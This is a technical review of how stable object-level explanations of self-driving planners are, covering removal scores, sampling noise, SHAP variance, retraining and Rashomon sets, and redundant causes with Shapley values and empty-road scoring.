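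The chance figures assume that each run ranks the 14 objects independently and at random. A given object then has a probability of $1/14^2$, or 0.5%, of keeping its first-run rank in both other runs. An object in the top three of one run has a probability of $(3/14)^2$, or 4.6%, of being in the top three of both others. The expected range of an object's three ranks is $(n^2 - 1)/2n$, which is 6.96 for $n = 14$.

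These chance levels are approximate because the scenes contain from 6 to 32 objects. In a scene with six objects, 2.8% would keep their exact rank by chance and the mean rank range would be 2.9. With 32 objects, the figures would be 0.1% and 16. Crowded scenes also contribute more objects to an average over all objects, so the true chance level for the rank range is probably somewhat above 7. The chance level for the top-three figure is even more approximate, because Panda and colleagues don't define exactly which objects they count. It falls to 1.9% if the 39.7% refers to all objects that reached the top three in at least one run, and rises to 21% if the 39.7% compares only two runs at a time.

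By any of these definitions, the rankings agree more than random ones would, so the removal scores contain information about which objects matter to the model. But the agreement is too weak for an investigator to rely on one run. An object that ranks second in one run may well rank sixth in the next, with the same car, software and photograph. The paper introduces AD and FD as "seed-stable" metrics, but they are stable only compared with scores from single paths.

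Repeating the whole explanation, including the image editing, might give even weaker agreement. The three runs apparently used the same edited images, so the figures exclude variation in how the image editor fills in the background. However, the model received one still image instead of its full input, which may have made its paths vary more than they would in a real car. Nobody has published the same test with the full input.

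### Does the model respond to the scene as a whole?

Panda and colleagues interpret the unstable ranks as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. They also found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one, and they conclude from both results that the model processes the image more holistically than people might expect. If they are right, removing one object at a time has a basic limitation, because the response to each removal depends on the rest of the scene.

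Seed instability is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. Even a model that uses the whole scene has a fixed average response to each removal, and with enough paths all three runs would converge on it. Cues that point the same way, such as a red light and a stopped car, would lower each other's scores, but they would do so equally in every run.

Whole-scene processing could produce unstable ranks indirectly. If many objects each have a small influence, their scores are close together and a little noise can reorder them. But ranks would also be unstable in a model that responds strongly to one or two objects and barely responds to the other twelve, because those twelve have nearly equal scores. Only the top of the ranking would distinguish the two models, and the paper's evidence there is mixed. About 40% of top-three objects stay in the top three, which doesn't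 fit a model with one or two dominant causes per scene unless the noise is large.

An error of 10 cm could move many objects several places in the ranking because their scores are close together. For three quarters of the objects, removal moved the average path by less than 0.516 m, so in a typical scene ten or eleven objects have scores within the same half-metre range. Among cars, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.054 m to 0.393 m.

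We can't tell whether the error is that large, because Panda and colleagues report no noise floor from unedited reruns and don't give the value of $K$. Noise almost always raises a removal score, so the quarter of cars with scores below 5.4 cm probably come from scenes where the noise was no more than about 10 cm. In those scenes, the ego car may have been standing still, with every draw keeping it there. The low scores don't limit how large the noise could be at a busy junction, where the model might draw several different manoeuvres.

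Another of the paper's results points away from the holistic reading. For each scene, Panda and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the highest AD lies above the scene's average. The mean was 2.43, and the value exceeded 2 in 148 of the 210 scenes, which they describe as widespread single-object dominance. They reconcile this with the unstable ranks by suggesting that the model responds to an influential region of the scene rather than to one particular object. But a threshold of 2 is less demanding for the highest score than for one chosen in advance, because the highest of 14 scores will often lie about 2 standard deviations above their average even if all 14 are only noise of the kind described above. The mean of 2.43 is somewhat higher, which suggests that some objects do stand out, but fewer than the count of 148 implies.

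The 49.3% figure (1,468 of 2,975 removals) also can't show whether the removals had real effects. If each removal had been equally likely to improve or worsen the best path, the expected count would be 1,487.5, with a standard deviation of 27, so the observed count is within one standard deviation of chance. This would happen if most removals did nothing and the change in accuracy came from fresh random draws, but also if the removals had real effects that helped the model as often as they hurt it. The measure is especially sensitive to luck because a single lucky draw determines the best path.

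Rerunning the explanation on the unedited image would distinguish between possible causes of the unstable ranks. If two such runs differ by about as much as a run with an object and a run without it, the instability is mainly sampling noise. If they agree closely and the ranks still change, something else must be the cause, such as software that doesn't reproduce its own calculations exactly. Neither result would show directly that the model processes the scene as a whole. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove objects in combination or look inside the network, as Panda and colleagues did in a separate analysis of its layers.

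They also conclude that patterns across classes are reliable even though the scores of single objects are not. Averaging over 1,566 cars or 531 traffic lights cancels most of the random scatter but not the upward bias, which is larger in scenes where the paths scatter more. If traffic lights appear mainly at junctions and many of the cars are parked along quiet streets, part of the gap between their averages (0.48 m and 0.35 m) could come from a difference in noise floor between the two kinds of scene.

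### More samples and shared random numbers

The simplest remedy is to draw more paths. Suppose two objects shift the path in the same direction, one by 0.3 m and the other by 0.4 m, and individual paths scatter by 1 m. An experimenter needs about 540 paths per image to rank the two objects correctly in 95% of runs. For all 3,272 images in Counter-nuScenes, including the originals, that makes roughly 1.8 million paths. At the 99 milliseconds per plan that *Alpamayo-R1* reports from its road tests, drawing them would take about two days of continuous computing. Drawing this many paths per image is slow for a routine check but feasible for a study, or for a single accident with 15 objects in view.

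The original image needs more paths than the edited ones because every removal in the scene is compared with it. If its average path is 0.4 m too short, all removals that let the car drive further look 0.4 m more influential than they are, and removals that hold the car back look less influential. This error can reorder the whole list of removals. For a fixed total number of paths and $n$ removals, the best allocation gives the original image about $\sqrt{n}$ times as many paths as each edited image, or about four times as many for 15 objects.

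More paths only help if they are independent. A program might save time by writing the reasoning text once and then drawing all $K$ paths from it. If different texts would move the average path by a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the average is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

and no number of paths brings it below $\tau^2$. The experimenter would have to sample new texts as well.

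Another remedy is to give the original and the edited image the same random numbers. Each path for the edited image then has a partner that began from the same $\mathbf{a}_0$. If a particular start tends to produce a fast path, it probably does so with and without the parked van, and the excess speed drops out of the comparison. With a correlation of $\rho$ between partners, the variance of the difference between the two averages in each direction is

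$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{K}$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the example above needs about 54 paths per image instead of 540. For an unedited image, the partners are identical, so the noise floor is zero apart from hardware rounding.

Setting the same seed before each image may not give the decoder the same starting numbers. NVIDIA's sample code sets one seed, then produces both the reasoning text and the trajectory in a single call. If both draw on the same stream of random numbers, a longer text uses up more of it, and the decoder starts from different numbers. Generating the starting numbers separately and storing them is safer. Panda and colleagues report one seed per run but don't specify whether an original image and its edited versions shared starting numbers.

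The reasoning text limits how much sharing helps. Once a removal changes one word, the rest of the text may also change, and the pairs lose much of their correlation. Forcing the model to keep the original text would restore the correlation, but the text might still mention the deleted pedestrian, and the score would miss any influence the pedestrian has through the text.

Shared numbers can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. An engineer who always uses seed 42 will get the same ranking every time, however noisy it is. The original and edited images should share starting numbers within each comparison, but the comparison should be repeated with many different sets of starting numbers. The spread of results across those sets is the proper measure of uncertainty.

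### Random variation in SHAP

In Alpamayo 1 the randomness comes from the model. Explanation methods can also add randomness, even when the model always gives the same output for the same input. The best-documented case is SHAP, a widely used attribution method that measures how much a feature contributes on average when it is added to different subsets of the other features. A model can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a sample of other data, called the background. Most versions also try only some of the possible subsets. Using a new background sample or a new choice of subsets changes the scores.

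Hwang and colleagues tested this on models that predict loan defaults, income and diabetes from tables of 8 to 16 features. They trained a model once and explained each prediction five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time. For one neural network on a data set of 9,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the figures for the same kind of network were 4.4% and 5.9%. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

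As with the removal scores, much of the variation in SHAP shrinks when the sample grows. For the 9,000 borrowers, the set of the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, which has eight features, Hwang and colleagues could use all 313 training rows and every possible subset, and the disagreement practically disappeared. On a credit data set with 16 features, there were too many subsets to try, and for the neural networks the top three still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs under most sampling methods, even with all the training rows. (Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not fully control the random choice of subsets, so they don't attribute all of the variation to the background.)

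The results depended heavily on the agreement measure. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the straight-line distance between two lists of scores and counted how often it exceeded a reference value from a model of random variation. The share rounded to 0% in every case in their main comparison, including the one where the top three features changed in 49% of pairs. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical change is enough to swap them. The same can happen with removal scores in metres, so a change of only a few centimetres in the scores is weak evidence that the ranking held.

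Replacing the background data with a small number of typical cases, found by clustering, made the explanations much more repeatable but not more accurate. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with explanations that used all the training rows. For a decision tree on the loan data, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds. In effect, the clustered background consistently measures features against a slightly different baseline from the full training data.

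Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single list. In their example from the credit data, a model rated one loan applicant a bad risk with a probability of 94%. Over five runs, the rank of the loan amount varied between 1 and 6, and the rank of the applicant's credit history between 3 and 11. They define a stable core as the features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had none, while the median applicant in the data had three. A driving explanation could use the same format, with objects in the scene in place of features. An investigator could then conclude from an empty core that the runs so far do not identify a main cause.

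## Retrained models and different architectures

Retraining a planner can produce an equally good one that relies on different objects. Drawing more samples therefore shows more precisely how one trained planner responds when an object disappears, but not whether the next version will respond to the same objects.

### How equally good models come to differ

Suppose a simple model predicts how much an expert driver slows down from two cues: how close a pedestrian is, and how hard the car ahead is braking. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. Both cues have a variance of 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and the best value for each weight is 1. If training moves an amount $\delta$ from one weight to the other, the mean squared error rises by

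$$2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and random noise of variance 1 in the expert's behaviour, moving $\delta = 0.5$ of weight from one cue to the other raises the error from 1 to 1.025. A model with weights of 1.5 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the braking car and a model with these weights swapped therefore have the same error, only 2.5% above that of the best model. But when both cues are equally strong, the first model reacts three times as much to the removal of the pedestrian as to the removal of the car, while the second reacts three times as much to the removal of the car. With $\rho = 0.5$, the same shift in weight would raise the error by 25%, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

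In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) analyse the same linear case and describe a ridge in the loss, along which importance shifts from one feature to the other while the loss barely changes. Given enough data, a linear model still has a single best point on that ridge, and every training run will reach it. A large neural network has many such directions and is trained on finite data, so its initial weights and the order of its training examples can affect which solution it reaches.

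The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Spieker and colleagues define the Rashomon set for models trained on the same data as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}_{\text{val}}(f) < \hat{L}_{\text{val}}(\tilde{f}) + \epsilon \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, $\hat{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on held-out validation data, and $\tilde{f}$ is a reference model, usually the best one available. The tolerance $\epsilon$ determines how much worse than $\tilde{f}$ a model may be and still count as equally good. An older version of the definition uses the expected loss over all possible data, which nobody can compute.

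For a planner, the choice of loss matters as much as the choice of $\epsilon$. Two planners with the same average distance from recorded paths may have different collision rates in a simulator, so they could belong to the same set under one measure but not the other. Since the definition uses averages, two members of the set can also plan different manoeuvres in a particular scene. Their explanations should then differ, because they explain different decisions. Comparing explanations is more informative in scenes where the planned paths nearly coincide.

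### A hundred tree models and 32 graph networks

Spieker and colleagues published what they call the first measurement of the Rashomon effect for action prediction in real driving scenes. They combined nuScenes recordings with labels from DriveLM, a data set in which annotators marked the objects relevant to the driver's decision. This gave 2,131 scenes in which the recorded car's action was known and at least one object was labelled.

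They converted five frames of each scene into a graph. Each node is an object, and the edges describe how far apart two objects are, how they move and how they are positioned relative to each other, using words such as "close" or "far" instead of coordinates. The models had to predict one of twelve actions, each combining a direction (straight, left or right) with a speed (fast, normal, slow or not moving).

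One type of model processes the car and one other object at a time. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The object with the highest score for the action the car took counts as the cause. The other type is a graph neural network, which processes all the objects together. An attribution method then identifies the node that contributed most to the score for the action the car took.

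Spieker and colleagues trained 100 gradient-boosting models and 116 graph networks with different random seeds and kept those with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 gradient-boosting models qualified, since they performed within 2% of each other, but only 32 graph networks did. For each scene, the researchers used SHAP to rank the features of the object identified as relevant, and compared the rankings between models with Kendall's $W$. The last column gives the $W$ expected from random rankings when every model is included.

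| Model type | Models kept | Mean $W$, all predictions | Mean $W$, correct predictions | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Graph network | 32 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

A prediction is correct if the model picked the labelled object. The values over all predictions correspond to an average rank correlation between two models' feature rankings of about 0.31 for the tree models and 0.04 for the graph networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Graph networks with nearly the same performance therefore had almost unrelated feature rankings.

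$W$ may be higher for correct graph-network predictions because fewer models are compared, not because they agree better. If the calculation includes only the models that were right about a scene, it has fewer rankings, which raises the chance level of $W$. That level is 0.14 with seven correct networks. If only one network is correct, $W$ is 1 by definition, which could explain why the highest value in this group is exactly 1.00. Spieker and colleagues instead interpret that value as a sign that the networks sometimes agree perfectly. Their other measure, top-$k$ agreement, doesn't automatically rise when there are fewer models, and for the graph networks it was lower among correct predictions than among all predictions.

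The top-$k$ kappa of between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features is weak evidence of agreement, although Spieker and colleagues call it reassuring. On their version of kappa, random rankings also score well when $k$ is small. With 42 features, as in the tree models, random rankings would score about 0.91 for the top one, 0.58 for the top five, 0.27 for the top ten and almost zero for the top 20. The values for the graph networks' 45 features are nearly the same, so much of the decline in those networks' kappa at larger $k$ would occur even if the rankings were random. The tree models' kappa fell less, which fits their higher $W$.

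These figures compare rankings of relations, such as the distance to an object in a given frame, rather than rankings of objects. Two models could therefore both select the pedestrian and still rank its distance and movement differently. In the comparison across all predictions, some of the rankings may also belong to different objects. Spieker and colleagues don't report how often two models selected the same object, which would be the closest equivalent to comparing the top objects in two removal rankings. The models also aren't end-to-end planners, because they receive a finished graph instead of camera images and output an action category instead of a path.

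Variation in SHAP itself may also have lowered the agreement, particularly for the graph networks, but Spieker and colleagues leave the sensitivity of the explanation method to future work. They suggest two causes for the disagreement between models. A scene can contain several sufficient reasons for the same action, such as a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the road. Or a network may have more capacity than the task needs and so can represent the same function in many ways. They suggest in the abstract that ambiguity is inherent in the problem, but the large gap between the two model types on the same scenes indicates that the disagreement depends heavily on the choice of model.

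### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that disagreement of this kind rules out a single good ranking. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, and consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
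- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, meaning that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, the family contains models $f$ and $f'$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ and $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$. The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$, but faithfulness to $f'$ requires the opposite order.

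Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This confirms the reasoning but not the assumption, and it is difficult to know when the assumption holds. They address this with a second argument, based on symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the training method treats all inputs alike, then either feature is equally likely to rank above the other after training.

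Exact symmetry is rare in real data, so Caraker and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 50 gradient-boosting models with different seeds on a standard breast cancer data set with 569 samples and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair's flip rate is 50% when half the models rank its features one way and half the other. Two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. But each seed also changed how the samples were split into training and test sets. When the researchers kept the split fixed, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102, so retraining alone still made the order of nearly a quarter of the pairs unreliable.

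Correlation alone did not cause flips. Another pair in the same data, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three groups of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none of the pairs were unstable. The paper's subtitle, which rules out a faithful, stable and complete ranking "under collinearity" (strong correlation between features), is therefore too broad, because the features must also be similar enough in importance for retraining to reverse their order.

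The basic theorem applies to driving scenes. The removal score of object $j$ in a fixed scene for planner $f$ can replace $\varphi_j(f)$, since the proof only requires scores that can be compared. If one planner responds more to the pedestrian and an equally good one responds more to the braking car, no single strict ranking is faithful to both. In this form, the result is close to common sense, and it doesn't show how often such pairs of planners occur.

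The coin-flip argument is much harder to apply to street scenes than to tables. Every row of a table has the same columns, so we can ask what happens if two columns are swapped. The objects in a street change from frame to frame, and swapping a pedestrian with a car would produce a different scene because they differ in size, speed and position. Two pedestrians walking side by side are closer to interchangeable, but one is usually nearer to the self-driving car's path. Retraining may therefore reverse the attribution ranking of some objects and leave others in place, and only an experiment can show which.

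### Neural networks and changes of architecture

Planners are neural networks, which were less stable than tree models in the tests on tabular data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data and found flip rates above 10% for 380 of the 435 feature pairs. To check how much of this came from SHAP, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 47 pairs were unstable in that test, and 18 with larger samples. The order of worst perimeter and worst area never changed when the same network was explained again, but its flip rate between networks was 40%.

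Caraker and colleagues also examined attention weights in a small language model, whose design is closer to the transformers in recent planners. Across five training runs that differed only in the seed, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had a flip rate above 10%. They call this preliminary evidence, not an extension of the theorem. Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to what drives an output, as the PlanT 2.0 results showed.

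Changing the architecture adds another source of disagreement. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models on 24 tabular data sets, using only cases where all the models in the main comparison made the same prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between the explanations of two tree-based models, but 0.42 between those of a tree-based and a linear model. One reason is that a linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can't represent that a pedestrian matters only when the light is green. A tree can represent that combination, and SHAP then divides the credit for it between the two features.

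A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that model type drives disagreement. This fits the linear and tree models, but the neural networks disagreed with each other almost as much as with the other types. If the same is true of planners, retraining a planner could change its explanations nearly as much as replacing it with a different design.

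Thackshanaramana's main argument against the influence of training seeds rests on a controlled test using XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and a linear model had a correlation of 0.369. But Caraker and colleagues found that the seed has no effect in XGBoost unless the user turns on random sampling of rows or columns. Without that setting, all 50 of their models were identical. The perfect correlation may therefore come from comparing two identical models. Either way, the test included no neural networks.

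The comparison of PlanT with PlanCNN used different removal methods for the two models, but a test of camera-based planners could use a single method by giving every model the same edited images. Deleting agent queries doesn't allow such a comparison, because a query in one planner has no exact counterpart in another, and some planners have no queries.

### Measuring the effect of retraining on a planner

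The three-seed test of Alpamayo 1 changed only the sampling, so it doesn't show how retraining affects a removal ranking. To measure that, an experimenter would train several copies of a planner on the same data with different training seeds, keep those that drive about equally well, and remove the same objects from the same scenes for each copy. If the planner draws its paths at random, the experimenter would also repeat the removals on each copy with new sampling seeds.

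Suppose an object's true removal score varies between copies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{model}}$, and repeated measurements on one copy vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{rep}}$. After $R$ repetitions per copy, the variance between the copies' average scores is

$$\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rep}}^2}{R}$$

With $\sigma_{\text{rep}} = 0.4$ m and four repetitions, sampling noise alone gives each copy's average a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the copies' averages have a standard deviation of 0.22 m, differences between the copies account for only about 0.1 m. If it is 0.54 m, they account for about 0.5 m, more than the typical effect of removing a car in Counter-nuScenes. Without the repetitions, the experimenter couldn't tell these two situations apart.

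PlanT would be a practical place to start because its training data set is small and removing objects requires no image editing. Its paths aren't sampled randomly, so the main disturbance would be the order of the object list. Results for PlanT may not apply to a camera-based planner, where several traces of one object can affect the plan through different routes and each training run may weight those routes differently.

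As a related follow-up, Spieker and colleagues propose leaving out the objects that one of their models identified as relevant and seeing how the explanation changes. This would help to show whether the models respond to different but equally good reasons for the action or whether some respond to a coincidence in the training data, since the two cases look the same in their data.

### Averaging over models or explaining the one in the car

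Caraker and colleagues respond to their theorem by giving up completeness. They train many models, average the importance scores, and report a tie where the averages can't be separated. The number of models this takes depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between two features' scores and on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap from model to model. To put a pair in the wrong order at most 5% of the time, one needs about

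$$M \geq 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate of correlated pairs from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%.

Close pairs need far more models: the formula requires about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area, and their flip rate was still 29.8% with averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that it fell to zero with averages of 50. But they had only 50 models, so if each average used 50 different models, all the averages were identical and no flip was possible.

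Training 25 tree models takes minutes, but training 25 copies of a planner on NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of driving would take far longer, and there is no quick alternative. Caraker and colleagues also derive a lower limit, proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, on the number of trained models that any method needs to certify that a pair's order is stable.

An average across models may not describe any one of them. Suppose removing the pedestrian shifts one planner's path by 11 m and another's by 1 m, and removing the braking car does the reverse. Both objects average 6 m, so they would be reported as equally important, although each planner's path depends far more on one than the other. Caraker and colleagues count such a tie as faithful because it ranks neither object above the other. But an investigator can't use it to explain why a particular car didn't stop. Caraker and colleagues accept this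 limit, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

An average is more useful for questions about a training method. If most copies of a planner respond to brake lights more than to pedestrians, the fault probably lies in the data or the training objective, and retraining with a new seed is unlikely to fix it. If only one copy in ten does so, the developer can choose a different copy. For questions like these, Spieker and colleagues suggest a consensus explanation, made up of the features most consistently identified as important across models in the Rashomon set. Unlike an average, it would leave out an object that matters a great deal to a few models and very little to the rest. They also suggest using disagreement between models to measure uncertainty.

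Thackshanaramana tested a measure of this kind, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models for one case. When four models had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. Below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time. The thresholds came from the same tabular data as the test, and Thackshanaramana calls the measure a heuristic without statistical guarantees. In driving, a developer could take a low value as a warning that the explanation will probably change after the next retraining, even though it may be correct for the current planner.

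Another option is to average over scenes instead of models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of each image by importance and combines the rankings over a whole test set. It then compares the combined rankings between models to detect whether a classifier depends on a misleading cue. The paper reports that the correlations between rankings were stable across seeds for photographs of faces and for medical scans. In those images, a given region often shows the same part of the face or body, whereas a region of a street image can contain a bus in one frame and empty road in the next. A driving version would therefore have to group the scores by type of object, as Panda and colleagues did. It could show that a planner generally neglects cyclists, but not whether it neglected a particular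 cyclist before a crash.

An explanation of one crash has to come from the exact weights that were in the car. Other members of the Rashomon set are irrelevant, and the theorem does not prevent such an explanation, because a ranking for a single model can be both faithful and complete. But a software update that changes the weights produces a new planner, and the old ranking is not guaranteed to apply to it, even if the new planner's driving score is the same or better.

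A manufacturer would therefore have to archive the weights of every released version and repeat the removals on the same set of scenes after each update, so that the versions can be compared. If the scores change by no more than they do between repeated runs of the old version, there is no evidence that the update changed what the planner responds to. If a pedestrian's score falls by several metres, well outside that range, engineers can examine the scene before release. The lower score might mean that the new planner has stopped responding to the pedestrian, or that it now also responds to the braking car and would slow down with either one removed.

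## Objects that stand in for one another

If a planner would slow down for either of two objects, removing one changes little because the other is still there, and both get low removal scores. This happens even when the planner always returns the same path for the same scene, so drawing more samples or fixing the weights does not prevent it.

### Two oncoming cars

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that wants to turn left at a T-junction but stops for two approaching cars. If either one is removed, the car still waits for the other, so both removal scores are zero even though the car is waiting for nothing else.

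A real planner would probably not respond to both cars in exactly the same way. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the car in question is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the planner brakes by

$$v = 10\,\max(x_1,\ 0.9\,x_2)\ \text{m/s}$$

With both cars present, the model slows by 10 m/s. Removing car 1 reduces this to 9 m/s, so car 1 scores 1. Removing car 2 changes nothing, so car 2 scores 0. Together, the scores account for only a tenth of the braking they should explain. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ignore speed changes of up to 2.0 m/s in their study of PlanT 2.0, so they would count neither car as relevant. They also judge attention weights against the removal results, so in a scene like this one they would treat attention to either car as an error.

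SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is calculated by adding the objects to an empty scene one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each object's contribution. If car 1 comes first, it contributes 10 m/s and car 2 contributes nothing. If car 2 comes first, it contributes 9 m/s and car 1 contributes the remaining 1 m/s. The averages are 5.5 m/s for car 1 and 4.5 m/s for car 2, which add up to the full 10 m/s.

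Another training run might swap the weights, so that the planner brakes by $10\max(0.9\,x_1,\ x_2)$. Both planners produce the same plan when both cars are present, so no test on the full scene could tell them apart. But the removal scores for cars 1 and 2 are now 0 and 1, the Shapley values are 4.5 and 5.5, and both methods rank car 2 first. As with the correlated cues in the retraining example, each ranking is correct for its own planner.

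Shapley values don't make this ranking more stable. With only two objects, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between their removal scores, because both depend only on how the plan for car 1 alone differs from the plan for car 2 alone. But the Shapley values of 5.5 and 4.5 correctly suggest two causes of similar size, while the removal scores of 1 and 0 suggest a weak cause and an irrelevant object.

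With a third object, the two methods can also rank the objects differently. Suppose a parked van reduces the speed by another 2 m/s regardless of what the cars do. Removal ranks the van first for both versions of the planner, with a score of 2. That ranking stays the same after retraining, but it is misleading because the oncoming cars account for five times as much braking. The Shapley values rank both cars above the van.

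Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for researchers who switch off parts of a neural network to see what those parts do. Mueller considers simultaneous redundant causes rare in the real world, but they occur often in traffic, for example when a red light and a car stopped in front of it each give the self-driving car a reason to stop. Mueller also points out that causes inside a network often add up instead of replacing one another, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own. Causes in many street scenes may add up in a similar way.

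None of the driving studies discussed here measures how often objects hide each other's influence. Manalu and colleagues found that most of the DriveLM samples they inspected had no single removable object that a model's own reasoning would identify as the key to its manoeuvre. Redundancy could explain some of these cases, but so could causes that can't be deleted, such as the road layout. Redundancy also pushes scores towards zero, which may account for some of the rank changes that Panda and colleagues found on Alpamayo 1.

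Outside driving, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the credit for a task among several cooperating language models. In one example, the reference calculation credited three of the models with 3, 11 and 0. Leaving out one model at a time gave them 0, 8 and 0, so the first model lost all its credit.

### Two slow cars side by side

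The PlanT 2.0 study also contains the opposite case. Two slow cars are ahead, one in each lane, and the self-driving car has to slow down behind them. Removing either one would open a lane and let the self-driving car pass without slowing down, so both count as relevant. In a simplified version, the planner brakes by $10\min(x_1, x_2)$ m/s. Each car then has a removal score of 10, so the scores add up to twice the actual braking.

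| Scene | Removed from the full scene | Added to an empty road | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oncoming cars | 1 and 0 | 10 and 9 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| The same, weights swapped | 0 and 1 | 9 and 10 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| Two slow cars, one per lane | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

The zeros in the last row are for scores based on speed. A slow car in the self-driving car's own lane would still make it change lanes, so a score based on the path would be nonzero for that car but not for the one in the other lane.

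Removing an object tests whether it was necessary for the plan, given everything else in the scene. Adding it to an empty road tests whether it was sufficient by itself. Oncoming car 1 is sufficient for the full braking but hardly necessary, whereas each slow car is necessary but not sufficient. To find out whether the car would have stopped without a particular vehicle, an investigator needs the removal score, even if it is zero. However, a zero score does not show that the planner ignored the vehicle.

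### Starting from an empty road

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo propose the second test as a replacement for removal. Their score for object $i$ is the average distance between the plan for a road with only that object, $x_{\{i\}}$, and the plan for an empty road, $x_\varnothing$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \mathbf{p}_t(x_{\{i\}}) - \mathbf{p}_t(x_\varnothing)\right\rVert_2$$

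For $n$ objects this takes $n + 1$ plans, the same number as removal.

They tested it on Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate modules, so the results don't come from an end-to-end model. They skipped the perception stage and gave the planner each object's exact size, position, speed and future path. The scenes took place at a single T-junction in the CARLA simulator, with one lane in each direction, no traffic lights and no road users other than vehicles. The SUMO traffic simulator supplied 10,000 scenes with between 50 and 400 vehicles per square kilometre.

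The scores ranged from 0 to 10.4 m. In one example, a car turning left across the junction moved the five-second plan by 6.1 m on average. In another, a car that stopped to give way scored zero, although a data set labelled by people counts such a car as important. Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their scores are more accurate than human labels. But the people were judging which objects could influence a driver, not how far each object moved the plan. The paper also supports the comparison with only this one example instead of a count.

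Replanning for each object takes Autoware about 160 milliseconds, or nearly five seconds for 30 objects. Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore trained a gradient-boosting model to predict the score from the positions, speeds and intended routes of the car and the object. Each prediction takes 0.9 milliseconds. On the 20% of the data they held back for testing, the model's typical error was 0.5 m, and it explained 79% of the variation in the scores. They call any object with a score above zero relevant, but with errors of half a metre, the model can't reliably distinguish a score of zero from a small positive one. The predictions also apply only to this planner at this junction, so a new version of the planner would need new training data.

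Other objects can still distort an object's score when the reference scene is empty, although Lusvarghi and colleagues claim that an empty scene removes all such potential confounders. Each object's future path comes from the simulation with all the traffic in it, so a car that brakes for the car ahead will still brake when it is alone on the road. The method also misses causes that only work together, like the two slow cars. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave to future work how objects affect each other's relevance.

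Stability improves mainly from one frame to the next. If oncoming car 2 turns off the road, the removal score of car 1 jumps from 1 to 10 m/s, although neither car 1 nor the planner has changed. Car 1's Shapley value rises from 5.5 to 10 m/s, while its empty-road score stays at 10 m/s.

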